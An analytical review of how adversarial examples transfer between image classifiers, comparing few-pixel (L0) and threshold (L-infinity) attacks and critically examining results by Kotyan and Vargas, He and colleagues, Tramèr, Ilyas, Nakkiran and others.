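An L0 attack picks the coordinates where the source's gradient is largest, and a large entry is less likely than a small one to have the opposite sign on another network. Suppose the entries of both gradients are normally distributed and correlated so that their signs agree 55% of the time overall. The source's 30 largest entries would then agree with the target about 68% of the time. Net agreement would rise from 3, the expected value for 30 random coordinates, to about 11, which is two standard deviations above zero. This would remove most of the L0 attack's disadvantage.

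The straight-line approximation is also worse for few-pixel changes. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates an upper bound on transfer from Yang and colleagues (2021). The bound depends on gradient similarity, gradient size and a term βε², where β limits how fast the gradient can change and ε is the size of the perturbation. At th = 1, Kotyan and Vargas's few-pixel examples were more than four times as large in L2 as their threshold examples. Because ε is squared, the term is roughly twenty times larger for the few-pixel attack. Changing a pixel by 200 steps can move the image so far that the gradient at the original image no longer predicts how the network responds. The bound does not show whether the curvature helps or hurts the attack.

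Query attacks do not follow g_s either. The averaging in CMA-ES can approximate it, so the threshold attack probably has a component along the gradient. Differential evolution keeps any pixel change that lowers this particular source's score, whatever the reason. Square Attack's initial stripes use no information from the source, yet they can be enough to fool it. When such a pattern works on several networks, it does so because the networks are generally fragile, not because the attacker learned anything from a source.

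### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

An attack can succeed in directions other than the gradient. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts how many such directions can be mutually perpendicular. If a perturbation needs only a fraction α of the effect it would have along the gradient, up to 1/α² perpendicular directions can each provide it. For α = 0.15, the limit is 44.

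For a fully connected digit classifier and an L2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source, 25 of which also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. Convolutional networks shared fewer directions. On average, 15 fooled the source and only 2 of those transferred, though mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. The budget was large, equivalent to changing every pixel of a digit image by about 46 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. They left the equivalent construction for L-infinity as an open problem.

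They also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. Along an adversarial direction, the source's boundary was 1.64 from the original image, and the boundary of a second, undefended network was on average only 0.32 from the source's. A perturbation therefore needs to go only modestly past the source's boundary to cross both, but minimum-norm examples barely pass it. In *FlyHack*, transfer between fly-vision models was 15% when each perturbation was scaled to the smallest size that fooled its source, and 61% at a fixed budget. Searches that stop at their first success may lose transfer in the same way.

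Some adversarial directions can be found without a source network. Tramèr and colleagues moved images of 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 98.2% to 39%, that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. An L-infinity version on all ten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, left accuracies between 2% and 66%. In a sparse version on malware, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 binary features cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%, both from above 94%. Differences between class averages can therefore produce examples that transfer under both L0 and L-infinity.

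They may also explain a result in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Two randomly initialised networks for telling cats from dogs started with adversarial directions at nearly 90° to each other. After a single training step the angle was under 40°, although both networks still had an accuracy of 50%. One step is too little to learn what a cat looks like, but it is probably enough to turn both networks' adversarial directions towards the difference between the average cat image and the average dog image.

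Two models can both be accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples without being fooled by the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues coloured two central pixels in images of 3s and 7s so that the pixels together indicated the digit, but neither did alone. A quadratic model learned to rely on the pair, and flipping the sign of both pixels fooled it. A linear model could not use the combination, so this change did not affect it, and the perturbations that fooled the linear model did not fool the quadratic one. On the unaltered images, adversarial examples transferred between the two kinds of model more than 60% of the time.

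### Shared features and superposition

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that separately trained networks become sensitive to the same changes because of the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the image. Photographs contain many useful features that are not robust. A network trained only for accuracy will use them, and another network trained on similar data will probably learn the same ones.

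In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images until a network assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled the images with that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when all images from the same original class got the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are associated with the classes in ordinary images. They then trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

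Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that, in the version with random classes, faint traces of robust features account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. This explanation applies less to the fixed-rule version, because there the robust features point to the wrong class.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a way to construct adversarial examples that do not transfer. The method pushes an image towards a wrong class on one ResNet18 while keeping the predictions of ten others correct. The table gives results for targeted attacks on newly trained ResNet18s.

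| Attack | Fools its source | Transfers to a new network |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ordinary gradient attack | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| L-infinity, Nakkiran's version | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| L2, ordinary gradient attack | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| L2, Nakkiran's version | 99.3% | 1.7% |

A network trained on relabelled images of the new L-infinity kind classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, against 23.7% with the ordinary attack. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this strengthens their case, since the examples that contain no useful features are also the ones that do not transfer. That seems right about transfer. But the transfer rate fell from 52.1% to 0.8% while the norm, the budget and the direct success rate stayed nearly the same, so those three do not determine it. A query attack does not select for transferable examples, although some kinds of example may be easier to find.

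The norm matters because it determines the worst permitted change to a feature. If a feature averages some pattern over all 3,072 colour values, an L-infinity attack at th = 10 can shift it by 10 steps, while an L0 attack that completely changes ten pixels can shift it by at most 2.5. If a feature depends on one pixel, the L-infinity attack can shift it by 10 steps and the L0 attack by up to 255. The two families therefore exploit partly different features, and two networks may share one kind more than the other. The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and of Nakkiran do not test this, because none of their attacks was sparse.

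A more recent proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these small side effects. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this explanation on small synthetic networks with a layer narrower than the number of classes. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its features differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. Correlations across all the classes made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and the rate rose to 98%. With a layer wide enough to give each class its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial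 examples.

The evidence from realistic networks is less direct. On CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues limited a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to two dimensions before its final layer. The overlap between class directions then predicted how a perturbation affected classes other than the original and the new one, with a correlation of 0.89, but the network's accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was 0.16. Strong weight decay restored the correlation to 0.79 without any narrow layer. Overlap patterns were similar across separately trained networks, as transfer would require. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models and, by an indirect measure, in ResNet18. They studied the robustness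 of single networks and did not test transfer.

This geometry predicts that if two networks arrange their features the same way except for a rotation, the same input perturbation is best for both, but a perturbation written in one network's internal coordinates points the wrong way in the other. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found independent evidence consistent with this in image classifiers, where attacks on the pixels transferred but attacks on internal representations hardly did.

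### What one changed pixel does inside a network

These accounts mostly concern changes spread over the whole image. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced the effect of a single altered pixel through ResNet. At every convolutional layer, they took the difference between the activations for the original and altered images and plotted the largest difference at each position. In a successful attack, the difference began at one point and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

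However, an attack can fail even if the difference it causes spreads. When moving the pixel made the attack fail, the difference sometimes faded out, but in one case it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, while the network's confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. On average, the differences were about equally strong in the 318 successful and 682 failed attacks. The pixels changed in successful attacks tended to be nearer the centre of the image.

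In their second experiment, they tested how much the pixel's exact position matters by applying the same colour change from every successful attack to another pixel of the original image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack on 5,000 images | 59% | 33% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| Same change at an adjacent pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |

The last two rows count only images on which the original attack had succeeded. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, the patches of the image that feed a single neuron, rather than individual pixels. They add that similar architectures should give similar results because their receptive fields are similar. Another likely reason is that a convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so moving the pixel by one position mostly moves its response by one position.

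For an example to transfer, then, the target does not need to be sensitive at exactly the same pixel as the source. A weak spot one pixel away may be enough about a third of the time. But each test used only one network, and the similar figures for LeNet and ResNet do not show whether the two are sensitive in the same places.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Gradient alignment describes what two networks have in common at one image, while class averages, shared features and superposition are possible reasons for it. Together they give several predictions about transfer rates that count only examples that fooled the source:

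- L-infinity transfer should differ sharply between pairs of networks, from nearly none to nearly all. L0 transfer should be more middling, with the outcome depending more on the individual image.
- L0 transfer should rise with the number of changed pixels wherever L-infinity examples transfer well, because chance disagreements matter less as coordinates are added. If transfer is already high with very few pixels, the source's top-ranked pixels probably matter to the target too.
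- In both families, examples that go well past the source's boundary should transfer more than examples that stop just beyond it. If matching the two families on this distance removes the gap between them, the norm was not the cause.
- If both families exploit the same shared features, the same targets should be easy for both. Mamede and colleagues give a reason for doubt: among their deepfake detectors, a shared architecture mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another.
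- One-pixel examples should fool a target with unrelated weak spots about as often as a randomly placed pixel does, which was 3% to 5% in Vargas and Su's test. A rate well above that would suggest that the networks are vulnerable in the same places, or that the target is unusually fragile.

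## The experiment that transferred both families between the same networks

Kotyan and Vargas ran their transfer experiment to look for a faster way to test networks. Testing one CIFAR-10 network with both attacks, at four budgets and on 100 images, takes up to 32 million queries, while trying an existing adversarial example takes one. If examples made on old networks also fooled new ones, a researcher could store them and check a new network almost at once.

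The experiment tested the few-pixel (L0) and threshold (L-infinity) examples made on each source network against the other networks. The examples came from 100 original images, with th mostly between 1 and 10 and never above 127. The results form two matrices, one per family. Each row is a source, each column is a target, and each cell gives the transfer rate from that source to that target.

The article presents both matrices in a figure, but its text and tables do not give the value of any cell. Kotyan and Vargas do not name a strongest source, a most fragile target or a pair that stands out, and they give no average for either attack family. They conclude, without quantifying either claim, that transfer depends little on the attack family and that L0 examples transfer less than most L-infinity ones.

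### Every example had its own budget

According to the figure's caption in the first version of the study, Vargas and Kotyan's *Model Agnostic Dual Quality Assessment for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), th was the smallest value that fooled the source network on each image. The th values "mostly" between 1 and 10 were therefore set per image, not pooled from several fixed budgets. Later versions leave this detail out, but it fits the small L2 sizes of the 2022 article's threshold examples at th = 10. On ResNet, their mean L2 size was 64.5, against 403 in the preprint's own size comparison.

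If so, nearly every example in the matrices fooled its source network, and failures on the source do not lower the transfer rates. The exception is CapsNet, which the few-pixel attack failed to fool on 12 of the 100 images. The examples also lie only just past the source's decision boundary, so they should transfer weakly.

The budgets also differ from row to row, since a robust source takes a larger change to fool. Other results in the article give a rough estimate of the difference. Kotyan and Vargas tracked each network's direct success rate as th rose to 127 and calculated an area that grows with the network's robustness. Dividing that area by the 100 images gives the mean, across the images, of the smallest th that fooled the network, to within about one step.

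| Source | Few-pixel attack, mean th (pixels) | Threshold attack, mean th (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| WideResNet | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Network in Network | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| ResNet | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| DenseNet | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| AllConv | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| CapsNet | 24.9 | 4.0 |

(The few-pixel figure for CapsNet counts the 12 unfooled images at the maximum. Without them it is about 11.)

An example made on AllConv therefore changes several times as many pixels as one made on LeNet. Larger changes should fool more targets, so AllConv could look like the better source simply because it is harder to fool. Comparing rows of the matrix can't rule this out. Comparing targets within a row is safer, because they all receive the same examples.

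The budgets also have long tails, which the means don't show. The threshold attack had fooled DenseNet on 68 of 100 images by th = 3, but it still failed on 26 at th = 10. If the transfer experiment used all 100, about a quarter of DenseNet's threshold examples had budgets above the usual range, and those probably transferred best.

### Why the two families might look alike

Kotyan and Vargas claim that transfer is mostly independent of the attack family, which seems at odds with their argument elsewhere in the article that the families differ so much that an evaluator needs both. In direct attacks at th = 10, CapsNet was far more vulnerable to the threshold attack than to the few-pixel attack, and the reverse was true of the adversarially trained ResNet. They report that most of these differences disappear in transfer.

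The differences under direct attack come from two networks, CapsNet and the adversarially trained one, and would disappear if those two stopped standing out. When the seven ordinary networks are ranked by the areas behind the table above, six keep the same order under both attacks, from AllConv as the most robust to LeNet as the least. CapsNet ranks first against the few-pixel attack but fourth against the threshold attack.

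The design of the experiment makes that likely when CapsNet is the source, because its resistance to few-pixel attacks leads to larger pixel budgets rather than fewer successful examples. When CapsNet is the target, the examples have already been found and no further search is needed. Some of its apparent resistance probably came from the search, since differential evolution had found ten-pixel examples for more of its images than CMA-ES did.

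The two matrices could also look alike because the targets misclassified some images even without an attack. The article does not mention removing images that the target had already misclassified. The preprint used 100 correctly classified images for some experiments and 100 random ones for others, and the transfer caption mentions only "original images". Even if the source classified them all correctly, the target may not have. The risk is greatest for LeNet and the ResNet defended by total variance minimisation, the two least accurate targets.

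Suppose a target misclassifies a share e of the unaltered images and keeps getting them wrong, while the attack fools a share t of the others. The measured transfer rate is then e + (1 − e)t. With e taken from each network's error on the whole test set, and t set at an invented 20% for every target, the result would be:

| Target | Error on unaltered images (e) | Measured transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
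| WideResNet | 4.9% | 24% |
| LeNet | 26.4% | 41% |
| Total variance minimisation | 52.5% | 62% |

These errors would raise the same columns in both matrices and narrow any gap between the families. If t were 20% for L0 and 40% for L-infinity, the gap would be 19 points on WideResNet but under 10 on the defended network. The true values of e are probably lower than those in the table, because images that one network classifies correctly tend to be easier for others too.

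The similarity between the matrices may well be real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of it would appear even if the two attacks had nothing in common.

### Do few-pixel examples transfer less because of where the pixels are?

Because the L0 examples transferred less often, Kotyan and Vargas conclude that pixel positions, and how much the pixels vary, are more specific to one network than small changes across the whole image are.

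Sampling error alone makes single cells hard to compare. A transfer rate of 30% measured on 100 images has a 95% margin of about ±9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about ±13 points if the samples are independent. A gap in the same direction across many pairs would be more convincing, but the cells share their original images and networks, so averaging 40 of them doesn't give the precision of 4,000 independent images.

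The size of the examples supports the claim. At th = 10, few-pixel examples were four to five times as large in L2 as threshold examples on six of the seven networks, and about twice as large on CapsNet. They still transferred less, so the shortfall can't be due to their L2 size being too small.

A random-perturbation control, which Kotyan and Vargas do not report, would probably also strengthen the claim. It would change the same number of pixels at random, or shift every value by a random amount within the same limit, and count how often the target misclassifies the result. In Vargas and Su's locality test, moving a successful one-pixel change to a random position still caused misclassification 3% to 5% of the time. If ten random pixel changes each had that chance independently, at least one would succeed on 27% to 40% of images. That estimate is surely too high, because the test covered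 only images with a known one-pixel weakness, but even half of it would account for much of a 30% transfer rate. Random noise spread thinly over the image seems to cause fewer errors, as it did in the 2013 study of digits. Subtracting the random baseline would therefore probably lower the L0 rates more than the L-infinity rates.

The lower transfer rate of L0 examples is weak evidence that their pixel positions are model-specific. In the earlier sign-agreement example, changing ten pixels had the same average effect on the target as changing every value, but the effect varied much more. This variability can make L0 examples fail more often even if each of their pixels is no more specific to the source than any pixel in an L-infinity example. A few-pixel example also depends on exact colours, and a low transfer rate does not show whether the colours or the positions failed to transfer.

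One could test this by taking few-pixel examples that fooled the source, keeping the pixel positions, and searching for new colours that fool the target. If the old positions worked much better than random ones, the two networks would share vulnerable positions. Kotyan and Vargas report neither this test nor the opposite one, which would keep the colours and search for new positions.

### Images that only one family fools

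In the direct attacks on ResNet at th = 10, only one of the two attacks succeeded on around 17% of the images. Kotyan and Vargas take this as a reason to run both attacks even when the totals agree.

If the 17% is a share of all 100 images, it determines the whole overlap when combined with the direct success rates of 85% and 83%. The three figures can also be compared with what would happen if the two kinds of vulnerability were unrelated.

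| ResNet at th = 10 | Implied by the results | If the attacks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 75.5% | 70.6% |
| Only the few-pixel attack succeeds | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Only the threshold attack succeeds | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Neither succeeds | 7.5% | 2.6% |

If the two attacks succeeded independently, 27% of the images would be vulnerable to only one of them. The actual figure is 17%, a sign of shared vulnerability. Images that resist both attacks are also about three times as common as they would be by chance. The class results fit this, since birds and cats were easier to attack than frogs and trucks under both attacks, at both th = 1 and th = 10. Kotyan and Vargas attribute these differences to classes with similar features having closer decision boundaries.

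Some of the 17% may come from chance in the search. With ten pixels on ResNet, CMA-ES succeeded on six more images than differential evolution. If both ran on the same 100 images, CMA-ES succeeded on at least six that differential evolution missed, with the same norm and budget. Repeating each attack with a different random seed would show how much disagreement to expect within one family, but the article does not describe such a test.

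The 17% measures how many original images are vulnerable, not whether an example made on ResNet would fool DenseNet. Transfer depends on the particular change the search found. Both attacks might succeed against ResNet on one image, with neither example fooling any other network. On another image, only the few-pixel attack might succeed, but its example might fool every network in the study.

The overlap means that, at a fixed th, a comparison limited to successful examples would use partly different images for the two families. Letting th rise to 127 mostly avoids this problem, because both attacks then fooled all the ordinary networks on every image, apart from the 12 CapsNet images. However, the comparison then mixes examples made with different budgets.

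### Stored examples as a lower bound

The proposed shortcut tests a network on stored examples. Kotyan and Vargas call the resulting rate a lower bound, which is correct under certain conditions.

Suppose there are n images and a fixed budget. Let A be the set of images for which at least one permitted change fools the target. An ideal attacker, who always finds such a change if one exists, succeeds on exactly the images in A. Let T be the set of images for which a transferred example fools the target. If every transferred example stays within the budget, each one that fools the target was made by a permitted change, so every image in T is also in A. The transfer rate |T|/n therefore cannot exceed the ideal rate |A|/n.

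Adding sources tightens the bound. If an image counts when any of several stored examples fools the target, T can only grow, and it still can't exceed A.

A real search succeeds on some set S, which also lies inside A but need not contain T. Suppose ten images are all vulnerable, a search finds examples for four of them, and stored examples work on five, including three of those four. The transfer rate is then 50% and the search's success rate is 40%, and together the results show that at least 60% of the images are vulnerable. Kotyan and Vargas describe the transfer rate as a lower bound in relation to "real adversarial accuracy", by which they mean the success rate of an actual attack, but the transfer rate can exceed that success rate, as it does in this example.

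Their own experiments show that a search can miss many adversarial examples that another attack finds. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack that steps towards the nearest decision boundary with no fixed limit on the change, fooled LeNet on 31% of images, while changing one pixel fooled it on 61%. On the adversarially trained ResNet at th = 10, the threshold attack succeeded on 6% of images with differential evolution and 57% with CMA-ES. Anyone who had run only the weaker attack in either case could have learned more from a modest set of stored adversarial examples.

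The bound also fails when the budgets don't match. If an example made on CapsNet changes 40 pixels and fools LeNet, it doesn't show whether a ten-pixel change would fool LeNet. The matrices pool examples with th values up to 127, so their transfer rates can't be compared with a direct success rate at th = 10. A usable check would require sorting the stored examples by budget first.

### Hidden weaknesses and masked gradients

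Kotyan and Vargas see a further advantage in transfer when a defended network has masked gradients, meaning that the gradients around each image are close to zero or point in useless directions. An attack that follows those gradients fails even though adversarial examples lie nearby. In their view, gradient masking makes the examples hard to search for but doesn't stop them from transferring.

The argument is sound, since the attacker does all the searching on another network. It applies less directly to the few-pixel and threshold attacks, which never use gradients, but they can have a related problem. If a network gives almost exactly 100% to the correct class for every candidate, the candidates get nearly the same score and the search has little basis for choosing between them. Stored examples avoid this problem too.

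A network that resists direct attacks but fails on transferred ones almost certainly has weaknesses that the direct search couldn't find. A low transfer rate is much less conclusive, because the network may be robust or may make different mistakes from the source networks. Kotyan and Vargas give this reasoning but don't name any network whose transfer rate exceeded its direct success rate.

They also don't measure how well transfer rates predict direct success rates, for example by checking whether both rank the networks in the same order. Transfer rates would have to predict direct success rates to work as a fast robustness check. They recommend transfer at low th as a qualitative measure, and say that it approximates a network's robustness when many kinds of example are used. In the preprint's conclusion, Vargas and Kotyan said more bluntly that low-th examples "fail to give a good approximation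 of attacks" but do allow a rapid qualitative evaluation.

### The check inside an architecture search

The same two researchers, Vargas and Kotyan, soon relied on the check in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which used an evolutionary algorithm to look for network designs that resist attack without any special training. The algorithm creates and trains many candidate networks, and attacking each one directly would take far too long, so they scored the candidates on 2,812 stored examples made with both search methods at th = 1, 3, 5 and 10.

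| Source of the stored examples | Few-pixel | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 441 | 410 |
| ResNet with feature squeezing | 463 | 377 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 433 | 108 |
| CapsNet | 311 | 269 |
| Total | 1,648 | 1,164 |

A candidate's fitness was its accuracy on ordinary images plus its accuracy on the stored examples. The researchers also adapted two existing architecture searches, DeepArchitect and SMASH, to use the same kind of score. The last column below corrects for ordinary mistakes as before, assuming each network has the same error rate on the unaltered versions of the stored images as on the test set.

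| Search | Error on ordinary test images | Error on stored examples | Estimated share fooled, excluding ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vargas and Kotyan's search | 18% | 42% | 29% |
| DeepArchitect | 25% | 75% | 67% |
| SMASH | 23% | 82% | 77% |

Vargas and Kotyan appear to have used the same stored examples to select the evolved network and to report its final score, which makes the 42% closer to a training result than a test result. The results don't establish their claims that the network is inherently robust and rivals adversarial training. However, DeepArchitect and SMASH had the same target and did much worse, so a low error on this set was not easy to reach. The researchers suggest that those two searches covered too few kinds of design.

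A network can also score well on stored examples by being unlike the networks they came from. About four fifths of the set came from ResNet or defended versions of it. The evolved network has a quite different design, with fully connected layers between its convolutional ones and several parallel paths of different widths. A search that rewards low transfer will favour such a network whether or not it has fewer weaknesses of its own.

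The set includes only successful attacks, which are more common at large budgets, so it contains 1,065 examples at th = 10 and only 228 at th = 1. The 42% figure therefore mostly reflects the larger changes. It also pools both families, so it gives no separate transfer rates for L0 and L-infinity examples.

Vargas and Kotyan report no direct attack on the finished network. Running the few-pixel and threshold attacks on it would have shown whether it was robust or merely unlike the source networks. By then only one network was left to test, which would have taken up to 32 million queries, the same maximum as for any other network.

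## Transfer of sparse L0 examples

Kotyan and Vargas report that L0 examples transfer somewhat less than L-infinity ones, but they don't say how often either kind transfers. In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack* (2021), He, Wang and colleagues give figures for L0 on much larger images. They ran sparse attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with either Inception-v3 or ResNet-50 as the source, then tested the resulting examples on those two networks and on VGG-16 and DenseNet-161.

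They compared their own attack with three older attacks that use the source's gradients. PGD0, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019), is a fixed-budget attack that takes gradient steps and keeps only a set number of changed pixels. SparseFool treats the decision boundary as locally flat and looks for a sparse change that crosses it. GreedyFool changes the most influential pixels until the source gives a wrong label, then restores any that didn't need to change. SparseFool and GreedyFool are minimum-norm attacks, but each has a setting (λ and κ, respectively) that makes it change more pixels.

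In this table each colour value may change by any amount. Figures in italics are direct success rates on the source.

| Source and attack | Pixels changed | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inception-v3** | | | | | |
| GreedyFool | 98 (0.11%) | *100%* | 2.16% | 5.38% | 1.38% |
| GreedyFool, κ = 15 | 599 (0.67%) | *100%* | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| SparseFool | 232 (0.26%) | *99.90%* | 7.34% | 14.24% | 5.04% |
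| SparseFool, λ = 10 | 465 (0.52%) | *100%* | 11.76% | 24.50% | 6.96% |
| PGD0 | 501 (0.56%) | *56.50%* | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
| Generator | 411 (0.46%) | *61.24%* | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | |
| GreedyFool | 110 (0.22%) | 2.52% | *100%* | 8.88% | 1.80% |
| GreedyFool, κ = 15 | 376 (0.75%) | 29.12% | *100%* | 43.88% | 30.09% |
| SparseFool | 206 (0.41%) | 21.56% | *98.74%* | 25.34% | 9.90% |
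| SparseFool, λ = 10 | 331 (0.66%) | 27.18% | *100%* | 35.40% | 13.56% |
| PGD0 | 301 (0.60%) | 20.54% | *75.74%* | 43.50% | 16.72% |
| Generator | 296 (0.59%) | 25.90% | *79.04%* | 85.96% | 60.18% |

The rates include images on which the attack failed to fool the source network. They seem to exclude most of the mistakes the target would make without the attack, because VGG-16 misclassified only 0.58% of the examples in another setting.

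He and colleagues give the percentages, and the pixel counts follow from the input sizes of 299 by 299 for Inception-v3 and 224 by 224 for ResNet-50. On a 32 by 32 image, one pixel is 0.10% of the pixels and ten are 0.98%. Standard GreedyFool therefore changes about the same share of the image as a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, and the generator changes about the same share as a five-pixel attack. In absolute numbers, each changes about ninety times as many pixels as the corresponding CIFAR-10 attack.

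The absolute number of changed pixels matters for transfer because chance disagreements between two networks average out over many pixels. In the earlier illustration with 55% sign agreement, going from ten pixels to 411 would raise the net agreement from about half a standard deviation above zero to 3.5 standard deviations. High transfer rates on ImageNet are therefore a poor guide to how well ten-pixel examples transfer on CIFAR-10.

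### Minimum-norm examples barely transfer

With κ = 15, GreedyFool keeps adding pixels until the network's raw score for the best wrong class is 15 points above its score for the correct class. Transfer rises by a factor of 5 to 17, which is consistent with examples transferring poorly when the attack stops just past the source network's decision boundary. But the attack also changes three to six times as many pixels, so the increase could come from the greater distance past the boundary, the extra pixels, or both.

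PGD0's transfer rate also depends heavily on whether it includes examples that failed on the source network. Examples made on Inception-v3 fooled ResNet-50 on 21.95% of images, but fooled Inception-v3 itself on only 56.50%. If none of the failed examples transferred, the rate among the successful ones would be 39%, compared with 15.09% for the stronger GreedyFool setting, which changes more pixels.

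Newer minimum-L0 attacks change even fewer colour values. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the L0 count with a smooth approximation, which gives the attack a gradient to follow. A change of x in one colour value counts as x²/(x² + σ), where σ is a small constant, so a negligible change counts as nearly zero and a large one as nearly one. After each step, the attack resets changes below a cut-off to zero. It raises the cut-off while the image still fools the source network and lowers it when the image doesn't. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, the median example changed five colour values, which is at most five pixels.

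Cinà and colleagues compare attacks by direct success rate, perturbation size and amount of computation, but the main paper gives no transfer rates. An attack that removes every unnecessary change should leave its examples very close to the source network's decision boundary, so they probably transfer no better than those from standard GreedyFool.

### A generator with separate outputs for position and size

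He et al. trained a second network, the generator, to take any image and return a sparse perturbation for it, instead of searching for a perturbation separately for each image. The generator's encoder compresses the image, and two decoders use the result. The first decoder outputs the changes to each pixel's red, green and blue values. The second outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which becomes 1 (change this pixel) if it is above 0.5 and 0 (leave it alone) otherwise. Multiplying the color changes by these 0s and 1s gives the perturbation.

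Rounding prevents the second decoder from learning because the gradient is zero: changing its output for a pixel from 0.3 to 0.31, for example, leaves the rounded value at 0. Random quantisation solves this. During training, the generator rounds each position value with probability one half, and gradients flow only through the unrounded values. After training, it rounds them all.

The training objective is a weighted sum of three losses:

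- The adversarial loss is the source's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, with a floor at zero.
- The sparse loss is the sum of the position values, so every extra pixel has a cost.
- The quantisation loss is the distance between the position values before and after rounding. It pushes them towards 0 or 1, so that rounding them all later changes little.

The generator was trained on the whole ImageNet training set. After training, it takes 6 milliseconds per image, while the gradient attacks on Inception-v3 took between 7 and 63 seconds.

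The adversarial loss is floored at zero, so once the source misclassifies an example, moving it further past the source's boundary doesn't lower the loss. The high transfer rates therefore don't come from a deliberate push past the boundary like GreedyFool's.

### Does overfitting to the source explain poor transfer?

He and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of earlier attacks to overfitting. An attack that uses the source network's gradients at one image can exploit details specific to that network, while a generator trained on many images has to learn something more general. They tested this by training a separate generator for each test image, with Inception-v3 as the source.

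| Version of the generator | Pixels changed | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the full training set | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |
| Trained on each test image alone | 0.47% | 87.07% | 43.97% | 65.52% | 23.28% |
| No random quantisation in training | 0.47% | 19.92% | 29.06% | 50.88% | 21.44% |
| No quantisation loss | 0.93% | 53.04% | 51.94% | 75.98% | 40.92% |

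Training the generator on a single image raised success on the source and lowered it on all three targets, as overfitting should. But avoiding overfitting accounts for less than half of the full generator's advantage over GreedyFool. On ResNet-50, the full generator beats GreedyFool at κ = 15 by 49 points, and the single-image version, which has no extra data, still beats it by 29. Something else about the generator must help, possibly its convolutional design, which probably favours regular patterns over isolated pixels chosen one at a time.

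The evidence is also weaker if one counts only examples that fooled the source. The published totals give only a range for the transfer rate of these examples. For transfer to ResNet-50, the range is 41% to 100% for the full generator and 36% to 50% for the single-image version. These ranges overlap, so part of the 20-point difference could come from examples that never fooled the source.

The full generator fooled VGG-16 on 85.94% of images and its source network on 61.24%, so at least 24.7% of the examples worked on VGG-16 but not on the network they were made for. Without random quantisation, the generator fooled its source on only a fifth of images but still fooled VGG-16 on half. VGG-16 seems to be fragile in general to a few hundred strongly altered pixels. Placing 411 such pixels at random would show how fragile it is, but He and colleagues report no such control.

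### Targeted attacks and the weak pair

Targeted sparse examples rarely transfer. He et al. tried to make networks label images as "vulture" or "bubble", with Inception-v3 as the source and ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161 as the targets. GreedyFool's examples were given the chosen label at least 99.9% of the time by the source and at most 0.16% of the time by the targets. The generator's "vulture" examples succeeded on the source 34.28% of the time and on the targets at most 0.40% of the time. Its "bubble" examples transferred better, with success rates of 35.38% on the source and 10.38%, 9.08% and 3.66% on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-161.

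"Bubble" may be an unusually easy target label. PGD0 never made the source network predict it, yet VGG-16 predicted it for 6.50% of the same images. Some networks may simply tend to classify pictures covered with coloured specks as bubbles. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) later used the same target. With Inception-v3 again as the source, its improved generator, EGS-TSSA, made VGG-16 predict "bubble" for 53.72% of images and ResNet-50 for 34.68%. Those rates may not indicate how well the attack would transfer with a label like "vulture".

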